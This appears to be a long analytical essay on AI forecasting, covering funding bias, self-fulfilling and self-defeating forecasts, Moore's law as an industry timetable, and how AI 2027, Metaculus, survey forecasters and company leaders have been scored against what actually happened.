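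Bias is easier to demonstrate in test results than in forecasts, because other people can repeat the tests. In 2025 Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style. It differed substantially from the model the public could download, so its ranking was a poor guide to the released model.

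Sarma and colleagues also cite research by Yifan Mai and Percy Liang, who found that independent tests often produce much lower scores than developers report. Developers frequently prompt their models in unusual ways, which makes comparisons difficult. If each company chooses the method that gives its own model the highest score, the published scores will be too high on average, even if each developer honestly believes that its method shows what the model can do.

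The speed at which AI is automating AI research is especially hard to check. AI companies have the best evidence, such as records of whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code, but they keep most of it private, so outsiders often have to rely on what the companies' researchers say about their own work.

Such impressions can be wrong even when people have no reason to mislead anyone. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR had experienced programmers do tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the result is still a good reason to ask companies for measurements as well as opinions.

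Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share internal data with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. That promise is useful, but donors can still influence which subjects RAND has the money to study.

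### Does one funder tilt the field?

Critics can object more generally that Coefficient Giving pays some people to forecast whether AI will be powerful and dangerous, and others to reduce the danger. Alarming forecasts justify more spending on safety.

Open Philanthropy had a view about AI before it paid for many of the forecasts. It filed all six of its grants to AI Impacts under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the same heading it used for research on AI safety at the University of Texas. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists reducing existential risk among the purposes of a $6.3 million award.

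The overlap extends to research on whether long-range forecasting works, since Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study and employed both Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser later led its grantmaking on AI governance and recommended a $10.5 million gift to RAND. His reviews of old forecasts nonetheless gave little reason to trust long-range ones.

A donor can bias the published forecasts without asking anyone to change an answer. Suppose ten research groups honestly forecast when AGI will arrive, with five choosing 2035 and five choosing 2060. Their average is halfway through 2047. If a donor worried about AI funds four of the first five groups and only one of the others, the average among funded groups becomes

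(4 × 2035 + 2060) ÷ 5 = 2040.

Every forecast is sincere, but readers who see only the five funded ones get a date more than seven years earlier than they would from all ten. Disclosing who paid for the published forecasts doesn't remove this effect, because readers still won't see the other five.

Open data has a similar limitation. AI Impacts and Epoch publish enough for outsiders to repeat many of their calculations and challenge their methods. This protects against errors and selective reporting within a study, but it doesn't show which questions went unstudied for lack of funding.

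The strongest reply to the charge of bias is that groups with the same donor disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction tournament, the superforecasters thought AI much less dangerous than the experts did. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* mentions a $75,000 prize to the institute for its account of that tournament. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a project in which forecasters who disagreed about AI would work together. A donor that wanted only alarming numbers would be very unlikely to support this work.

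Everyone in this disagreement was willing to spend months estimating the risk of extinction from AI. People who consider the question badly posed, or think the money should go toward reducing present harms, are less likely to apply for a grant to do this. Funding several sides of an argument makes bias less likely, but the donor still influences which questions people argue about.

The errors found so far are also evidence against the expected bias. The institute's tournament participants and its current expert panel have both tended to underestimate AI progress, but they should have overestimated it if money from people worried about AI had encouraged exaggeration. Forecasting test scores is different from forecasting extinction, though, so these errors don't rule out a bias in the estimates of catastrophe.

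The risk of bias also depends on who receives the money. Most people who forecast on Metaculus have no grant from Coefficient Giving and nothing obvious to gain by agreeing with it. The donor can influence which questions appear on the site and whether the site survives, but it can't easily influence how thousands of users answer. A small research group that depends on one donor for its salaries is more exposed to that donor's influence.

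Medical researchers have compared drug trials paid for by manufacturers with trials that had other sponsors, and a similar comparison could test whether funding affects the accuracy of AI forecasts. Forecasters would declare their income and answer the same questions. Once the questions resolved, researchers could check whether people paid by safety donors expected events too early or people paid by AI companies underestimated the risks. The study would need a large enough group with neither source of income, and a funder with no stake in the result.

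## Do forecasts of AI change the future they describe?

Publishing a forecast can change what happens next, an effect called reflexivity. Publication makes a self-fulfilling forecast more likely to come true and a self-defeating one less likely. Gordon and Helmer discussed both in 1964, among the objections to their own Delphi study. If a trusted authority announced that the American economy was in excellent condition, they wrote, business morale might rise and improve the economy. If it announced that the Russians were about to win the race to the Moon, Americans might redouble their efforts and prove the forecast wrong.

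Self-defeating forecasts are hard to score, because a warning that people heed looks like an error. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a serious AI accident within five years. The government tightens its rules and no accident happens. Her Brier score is 0.64, while someone who said 10% gets a better score of 0.01. She may have been right about what would have happened without the tighter rules, but anyone whose forecast fails can say the same. Her claim would be more credible if she had said beforehand how likely the accident was with tighter rules and without them.

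### A panellist's objection

One of the 1964 panellists had raised the problem. Gordon and Helmer emphatically rejected the idea that publishing their results could hasten or delay the events. They were more concerned that a panellist might believe it could and adjust an answer accordingly, becoming in part a "would-be manipulator" of the future. Scoring does little to prevent this. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 20% chance but publishes 40% can expect to worsen her Brier score by only

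(0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04,

and if the event is decades away, she may never see the score.

Another objection was that such forecasts are circular, since stating a probability changes it. Gordon and Helmer answered with a short proof, and noted that Herbert Simon had published a more detailed one about election forecasts in 1954. Let f(x) be the chance of an event after somebody announces that its probability is x. The announcement is correct if f(x) = x. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody expects it, and higher forecasts prompt more precautions, so that

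f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x.

A forecaster who announces 60% lowers the chance to 30% and is wrong. One who announces 40% lowers it to 40% and is right.

The proof works only if people's response varies gradually with the forecast. If a government acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, and its action cuts the chance of the event from 60% to 10%, every possible forecast is wrong. The chance stays at 60% if the forecast is below 50%, and falls to 10% otherwise.

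A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct value. Suppose investors will fund a technology only if forecasters give it at least a 50% chance of working. With funding, its chance is 90%, and without funding, it is 10%. A forecast of either 90% or 10% would then be correct. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on many such questions and still have influenced the outcomes.

### Forecasts as instruments

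Three years later Helmer wanted forecasts to influence the future. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) said planners had abandoned the fatalistic view that only one future was possible. They now saw many possible futures and could change how likely each was, if only slightly. He wanted analysts to survey these futures, work out which ones served the public interest, and devise policies to make those more likely. According to Seefried, a new West German futures organisation repeated much of this in a press release the following year.

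*The Future of the World*, by the historian Jenny Andersson (2018), centres on this ambition and treats futurists' methods as tools for influencing and changing the world. In a review of the book titled *Intellectuals Melancholia*, Beckert (2021) summarises her argument that futurists soon realised they could not know the future, but saw that images of it could steer political and economic decisions, partly by closing off alternatives.

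There is strong evidence that futurists and their patrons had this purpose. Helmer stated it openly. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) shows that the Ford Foundation funded Bertrand de Jouvenel's Futuribles project as a liberal alternative to the Marxist-influenced planning of Third World countries. When de Jouvenel became more interested in the philosophy of conjecture, people at the foundation complained, and it did not renew the grant in 1967.

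It is harder to show that the forecasts shaped the future. Helmer told his Tokyo audience that a permanent Moon colony by 2000 was virtually certain. He was a well-connected expert speaking at the height of the space race, and governments could have chosen to build a colony, but his forecast did not lead them to.

### The demand for a wider circle

If forecasts help to shape the future, it matters who makes them. The journalist Robert Jungk, author of a best-seller about the making of the atomic bomb, attended a meeting of forecasters in the mid-1960s. According to Andersson, he compared them to cowboys and thought they were dangerously close to producing the world conflict they were predicting.

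In 1969 Jungk and Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, published a book from their project Mankind 2000. It estimated that governments, armed forces and large companies had ordered and paid for at least four-fifths of futures research. It warned that whoever has insight into the future "also controls some of the present", and called for the field to be democratised.

Jungk's practical answer was the future workshop, in which people discussed their fears and wishes about a shared problem, such as how a hospital was run or the future of the whole world. The method lasted, and Wendell Bell's standard English-language work on futures studies gives it a whole subchapter (Eberspaecher 2017). The argument also reached governments. Ideas Bank's *60 Key Works* describes a Swedish committee, led by the minister Alva Myrdal, which worried in the early 1970s that influential specialists would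 keep futures studies to themselves. The committee advised these specialists always to present several possible futures.

Delphi became a symbol of what these critics disliked because, in Andersson's words, it "never questioned" whether nuclear war was desirable. This is a little unfair to the 1964 study, whose war panel also assessed measures for making war less likely. But the experts proposed and rated those measures among themselves, which was what Jungk objected to. His own side did not fully meet his standard either. Andersson says the World Futures Studies Federation, which grew out of Mankind 2000, saw the world mainly from the perspective of European and American intellectuals.

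### Moore's law as a timetable

The best-documented case of a forecast becoming a target comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, since engineers then had to deliver the breakthroughs that would keep it true.

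IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains why chipmakers needed a shared timetable. A change to one step in manufacturing affects the firms that supply tools and materials for the others, and firms have to plan these changes long before the new chips exist. Moore's law gave everyone a date to aim for, so a supplier was less likely to spend years developing a machine that the rest of the industry wasn't ready to use.

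Sarma and colleagues report that the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. They also quote Moore, who explained in 1996 that every company knew it would fall behind unless it stayed on roughly that curve.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed Moore's law partly to sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so he and his closest associates promoted the law heavily and established the industry's roadmaps. The name embarrassed Moore for years. In a remark quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he said he grew more relaxed once the law "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

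The roadmaps are good evidence that firms planned around the forecast, but they don't show how much slower progress would have been without it. Mollick (2006) finds that the praise for Moore's law doesn't fit its actual performance, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* points out that its meaning has changed repeatedly. Changing the doubling period from one year to two cuts the predicted growth in the number of components over 20 years from about a millionfold to about a thousandfold. If people revise a forecast to match what the industry achieves, the industry will seem to have followed it.

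A shared target also has limits. *The chips are down for Moore's law*, a 2016 article in *Nature*, reported that the chip industry would soon stop pursuing that target.

### What AI forecasts have changed

There is less evidence about AI. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. This is plausible, but their worked example is Moore's law, and they don't measure the effect of any AI forecast. Beckert suggests that decisions based on Silicon Valley's visions of AI control society's future whether or not the visions come true. He says this in passing and doesn't trace any decision to a forecast.

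*AI 2027* offers the clearest evidence that an AI forecast reached people in power. According to Rodriguez, more than a million people read it in the first few weeks, including the US vice president, J. D. Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead writer, for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Soon after, Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper and was worried about the developments it described. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

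Vance had read a scenario in which an AI race with China ends in disaster, and he still gave the usual reason for racing. His remarks are good evidence that the scenario got his attention, but not that it changed American policy. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) quotes Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School as saying that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan even for AI's effects on the workforce.

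People with similar timelines have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would probably surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and cited this in arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also expected AGI soon, but want the United States and China to agree to slow down.

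Gordon and Helmer's Moon example suggests how such forecasts might work. If Americans hear that China is about to build AGI first, they may work harder and get there first themselves, making the forecast self-defeating about the winner. But if each side responds to warnings about the other, both will move faster and AGI may arrive sooner, so the same forecast could be self-fulfilling about the timing. Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI.

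Company leaders who forecast AGI are in much the same position as Moore, because they can spend money to make their forecasts come true, though Moore was predicting something people could count. When one of them says AGI will arrive within three years, the statement is partly a prediction and partly a plan, and outsiders can't tell how much it is of each.

Reflexivity also makes it harder to weigh the evidence for short timelines. Sarma and colleagues rate earlier timelines, rising investment and growth in computing power as highly robust signals. But optimistic forecasts may attract investment, which pays for more computing power, and models that extrapolate from that growth may then produce earlier dates. A reader who treats the three signals as independent evidence could be counting the same optimism several times. The additional computing power may still bring AGI closer, even if the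 original optimism was unjustified.

### Stating the assumptions

AI forecasters deal with reflexivity mainly by stating their assumptions. AI Impacts asks researchers when high-level machine intelligence will arrive if science continues without "major negative disruption". The survey's forecast therefore excludes a world war. It may also exclude an international agreement to slow AI down, since some respondents could consider this a negative disruption and others good policy.

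Forecasts conditional on policy, such as Metaculus's paired questions, are clearer than unconditional ones. A forecaster can give an accident a 60% chance without a new safety rule and a 20% chance with it. If the government reads the forecast and adopts the rule, neither estimate becomes wrong. The method works only for responses that someone thought to ask about.

The AI Futures Project has begun to publish its recommendations separately from its predictions. *AI 2027* described what its writers considered likely. Rodriguez and Cox explain that *AI 2040* describes what its writers think should happen. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to a verifiable ban on runaway improvement of AI by AI. The delay gives them a decade to work cautiously on making AI systems safe and spreading power over the technology widely. In 1967, Helmer had recommended much the same sequence of surveying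 possible futures, choosing among them and working out how to reach the better ones.

Readers who remember only the date may still mistake the plan for a forecast. Sun introduced her interview with Kokotajlo as a discussion of using scenarios for both "truth-seeking and advocacy". Someone who uses one scenario for both has a reason to make the future they want look easier to reach, or the one they fear look more likely, than the evidence supports.

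### The public's part

In *The Future Landscape*, Andersson (2008) places futures organisations on a spectrum from institutions that claim objective expertise about the future to those that develop ideas about it through participation and public debate. Most AI forecasting is closer to the first end. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and researchers survey the public, but the questions are mostly about what people expect to happen rather than what they want.

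The AI Futures Project's prizes for rival scenarios gave outsiders a larger role. Sun wants more pluralistic visions of life with AI and has proposed an event where people would write them. These efforts probably appeal most to people who already follow AI closely, whereas Jungk's workshops were for people with a stake in the problem, whether or not they knew anything about forecasting.

Accuracy is a good reason to prefer experienced forecasters for estimating how likely something is. In the extinction tournament, both the superforecasters and the experts easily beat a sample of the public. But their skill doesn't qualify them to decide which futures are desirable. For example, hospital staff and patients could hold a workshop on which decisions they would never want to leave to a machine, and forecasters could then estimate how different policies would affect the chance that people keep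 making those decisions. Integrated strategic forecasting, the method developed by RAND and Metaculus, could include such workshops, but at present policymakers help choose the issue and experts write the scenarios.

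## Are AI forecasters held to account for their errors?

Four tests show how accountable a forecaster is. The forecast should have a date and a clear definition of the event, so that others can check it. Someone should record it, so that the forecaster can't quietly change it. Someone should score it in public once the answer is known, and the score should have consequences, such as a prize, a job or a loss of reputation.

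Delphi studies did badly on these tests. They often recorded the dates the group predicted, but many of the questions were too vague to check, and organisers rarely went back to them. Panellists were also anonymous, so, as Sackman complained, nobody was accountable for the answers.

### Why futurists seldom checked

Clients often asked futurists how their forecasts had turned out, and many futurists had no good answer. The consultant Andy Hines explained why in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009). Futurists told clients that they offered forecasts to show a range of possibilities, and that trying to be right about something so complex was futile. Many forecasts were confidential because they belonged to clients. Futurists also had little incentive to go back to old forecasts, which changing conditions had made obsolete and clients had already acted on or ignored.

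These reasons are weak. Hines himself defined a forecast as a statement about how likely something is, and anyone with enough forecasts of this kind can check their calibration. A consultant who can't publish a client's forecasts can still privately tally how they turned out and publish the percentages. The clients evidently cared, because they often asked again.

Hines then graded 107 forecasts for 2025 from a 1997 book he had written with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie. Eighteen large organisations had sponsored the work and insisted on a best guess. Hines was grading his own team's forecasts, and because he did so 16 years early, he mostly had to judge whether they were "on track". One forecast was that energy use per person in rich countries would be about a third lower in 2025 than in 1990. He wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he rated it on track because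 higher prices might encourage conservation. Energy use per person fell by much less than a third. He was right to rate useful machine translation on track, but he gave the same rating to online voting in all the advanced nations, which did not happen.

Twenty years before Hines, Theodore Gordon (1989) tried to recall what he had hoped the field would achieve when he and Helmer were working on their Delphi study in 1963. He thought he would have named a profession with standards of excellence and a way of accumulating knowledge, better forecasting tools, a clearer understanding of what nobody can know, and wider awareness that present actions shape the future. In retrospect, he called most of these ideas naive. The hope for professional standards depended most on checking forecasts against outcomes, because forecasters can't otherwise learn which methods work.

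### Today's forecasters

Most producers of AI forecasts now pass more of the four tests than the old futurists did, but some pass far more than others.

| Producer | Checkable? | Recorded? | Scored in public? | Consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting platforms | Yes, though their AGI targets are narrow | Yes, for each user | Yes | Rankings and some prizes |
| Expert surveys | Near-term questions, yes; AGI, only loosely | Yes, usually as group results | Sometimes | Few for individuals |
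| Scenario writers | Numbers, yes; much of the story, no | Yes | Sometimes, often by the writers | Reputation and jobs |
| Modellers | Inputs, yes; AGI dates, not yet | Yes | Occasionally, in retrospectives | Mainly reputation |
| Company leaders | Often vague | In interviews and essays | Mostly by outsiders | Little visible cost |
| Sceptics | Varies widely | Mostly on blogs | Sometimes, often by themselves | Mainly reputation |

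Metaculus does best on these tests. Sarma and colleagues report that its combined forecast has been well calibrated on resolved questions. Those questions cover many subjects, so its record on AI could be weaker than its overall record.

Its forecast for AGI can't be scored yet, but the median has moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move, because if they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. Each year without AGI should also push the date slightly later. A shift of 37 years towards the present therefore suggests that users underestimated progress in 2020, or that the following years brought an exceptional run of surprises, though it doesn't show that 2033 is right.

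### The writers of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027* included many numerical predictions for specific dates, and in February 2026 its writers compared those for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means AI advanced as quickly as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as quickly.

The result depended on how the writers averaged 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The mean was 75% and the median 84%. The writers thought these figures gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged the categories instead and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. This choice made their scenario look less accurate, which is a good sign for accountability.

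They were also open about individual misses. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, although its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the $18 billion in the scenario.

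Other grades required much more judgement, such as the one for how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this measure scored only 17% mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the initial speed-up. The AI Futures Project had made its original estimate before METR published the trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The graders were therefore partly comparing an old opinion with a new one.

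The verdicts on the story itself left even more room for interpretation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged most of it to be on pace, but acknowledged that the leading American companies were closer together than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. One reader objected that the prediction of "frequently" updated models didn't specify how often. Another, commenting on a forum copy of the paper, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system is aligned (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

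In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. But they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly, so some of the improvement may come from the change in questions.

They also announced that their forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. This usefully separates technology from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If a predicted event doesn't happen on time, the forecasters and their critics may disagree about whether a company or government slowed development enough to void the forecast.

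### Dates that move back and forth

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writers started work on it. They later moved their dates back. In January 2026, tportal reported in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?"), a Croatian article based on the *Guardian*, that they now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

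Ten months later they moved the dates forward again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though the estimate was very uncertain and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that these figures would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought an AI system good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

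Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and mocking them for it encourages others to stay silent. But someone who revises often will probably have published at least one date close to the right one, and can point to it afterwards. Tetlock's tournaments avoided this problem by averaging each person's score over all the days a question was open. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance for the first 300 days of a year and 90% for the last 65, and it happens at the end of the year. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, but the average over the year is

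(300 × 0.49 + 65 × 0.01) ÷ 365 = 0.40.

Nobody appears to score the AI Futures Project's changing dates this way. The project publishes its past forecasts, so an outsider could score them once the events have happened.

### A yearly test

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AGI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several scores for the next four years. The forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems, by the middle of 2022, but the best system solved about 50%. Steinhardt published this result and a follow-up in 2023.

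The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, now runs a yearly survey of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts that the survey's 421 participants made at the start of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
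| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too low on five questions and too high on two. If every median had been well calibrated and the questions unrelated, a split at least this uneven would happen nearly half the time, so the split isn't evidence of a general bias. But the revenue forecast was badly wrong. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimated the true figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

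Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its AI systems were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category. A company's own ratings are a poor basis for scoring forecasts about it when the company can change the criteria.

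The survey was not an independent check on *AI 2027*, because its questions largely followed the same view of how AI would develop and the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis. Its participants came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Still, it fixed the questions in advance and ranked individuals by name, which Delphi's organisers never did.

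### Company leaders and their critics

Company leaders make some of the boldest forecasts about AI and usually leave other people to check them. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection of dated claims, includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It rates the forecast "mostly false" but warns that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Victor Taelin wrongly forecast that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

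The vaguer forecasts are harder to settle. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish. The head of Anthropic's coding tool said the same month that AI already wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But engineers also decide what to build and whether it works, so two honest judges could disagree about whether Amodei's forecast has come true. Sarma and colleagues report that Anthropic has also predicted that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and judges could similarly disagree about which systems count as "powerful".

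Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders only a little too optimistic. He wrote that what the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18. "A little" is a generous description of forecasts that were off by up to a factor of three. Mullins's rule for the old forecasts, which allowed an error of 30%, would have counted a six-month forecast as wrong if the advance took more than about eight months. Todd wasn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

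Sceptics can avoid scrutiny too, by calling a forecast hype without saying what they expect instead. Some do make forecasts that can be checked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called parts of *AI 2027* science fiction, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would complete more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes this forecast too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) explains that its author couldn't gloat about being right without publishing his forecasts first. It predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic already casts doubt on this, but people could disagree about what "meaningfully" means.

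In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster reviewed his predictions for the year five months early. By March, his forecast for the length of programming tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative. He had also predicted that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. He at first thought this prediction had failed, then found the evidence more ambiguous.

Outsiders have begun to do more of the checking. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is part of a website that keeps a record of AI forecasters and archives its news sources. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay claim by claim. The most important forecasts usually come due last, and the scorecard leaves his open, including AGI by 2027 and superintelligence in the 2030s.

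### RAND's verdict on the field

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet evaluate a forecaster's record on AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has resolved. They also found little independent validation of the models that most influence expectations, which usually come from one person or a small team. Critics have questioned the models' assumptions, but independent researchers have not systematically reproduced the results, looked for coding errors or tested other assumptions. Titotal's criticism of the *AI 2027* model is a rare example of how much such a check can find.

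Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, published in 2020, shows what even a late check can teach. It estimated when AI developers could afford as much computing power as they would need to match the human brain, and gave a median of about 2050 for AGI. A later retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quoted in the forum discussion of the *AI 2027* grades, found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing. Her large error was in how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but it was closer to 200%. Over five years, the difference is between

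1.3⁵ = 3.7 and 3⁵ = 243,

a factor of about 65. Her estimate had come mainly from one paper about an easier task. Because she had stated her assumptions separately, readers could find the one that failed. They can't do this with an expert who gives only a date.

RAND's review has its own accountability problem, because it calls for forecasters to be independent of AI companies, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. The researchers say they saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction. They checked every reference and corrected drafts that invented citations, confused different concepts or overstated a source's confidence.

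At least one such confusion remains in the review. Its discussion of AI Impacts' survey gives Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence instead of AI Impacts' own, which is much stricter. The mistake doesn't affect the review's main conclusions, but it appears in a passage about how much wording matters. RAND named the models and described the procedure, so readers at least know to look for such errors.

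### Do good scores earn trust about AGI?

Karnofsky and the researchers around Tetlock have improved on postwar futures studies. Kahn gave almost no exact probabilities, while today's forecasters routinely publish them. Some also publish embarrassing results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its superforecasters' forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that these improvements help with the largest questions. In a 2024 essay on estimates of existential risk from AI, they argued that there are no similar past events from which to calculate a probability and no accepted theory from which to derive one, which leaves personal judgement. A forecaster's success with elections or wars doesn't show skill at predicting something without precedent, and giving a precise number can make a guess look like a measurement.

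Exaggerated small risks are particularly hard to detect from scores. Suppose a hundred events each have a 0.1% chance, and none happens. A forecaster who says 0.1% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.000001, and one who says 3% gets 0.0009. The second forecaster has overstated the risk thirtyfold, but the difference in their scores would be too small to notice among ordinary questions, where scores are often 0.1 or more.

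Forecasters use short-range scores as credentials for long-range claims. *AI 2027* mentions that Lifland, one of its writers, ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The ranking is good evidence that he takes probabilities seriously and knows how to use them. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict when AI will replace human researchers, because the platform's questions were mostly about nearer and more familiar events.

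Kokotajlo has a more relevant credential, since his 2021 story was about AI and covered five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected more AI-generated propaganda than appeared. Alexander's assessment is favourable, but he also helped to write *AI 2027*. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the year after he published the story, so a good forecast may have helped his career.

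The AI Digest survey offers some direct evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate over the year than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers therefore couldn't use a year of good scores to decide which group to believe about 2030. Cotra came third in the survey, so someone can be very good at forecasting AI over one year and still have badly misjudged an important input to a forecast covering decades.

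Good scores on past forecasts are a sound reason to trust a forecaster about next year's AI systems, but a weak reason to prefer that forecaster's AGI date to someone else's. They are almost no reason to give more weight to the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

### Too fast or too slow?

A forecast can be wrong without being overconfident. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, but a forecaster who had given a range from 40% to 90% would not have been overconfident. The clearest recent examples of overconfidence come from people who gave probabilities, such as the superforecasters who were too sure that progress on the Mathematical Olympiad would be slow. Aidan McLau made a milder error in the other direction when he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in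 mathematics, in 2025, but no model did.

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated progress on test scores, although the SWE-bench results are an exception. But forecasts that AI would soon match people's general abilities, such as Musk's, have been too early, as many were in the 1960s. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can be proved too early, if its date passes, but not too late.

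Test scores may also exaggerate how useful AI is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the tasks AI could complete in real research were much shorter than *AI 2027* or projections from METR's tests had implied. The gap between OpenAI's data and those forecasts also widened between June and October 2026. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark, so Naam can be right about real work even if Todd is right that most people underestimated AI's progress.

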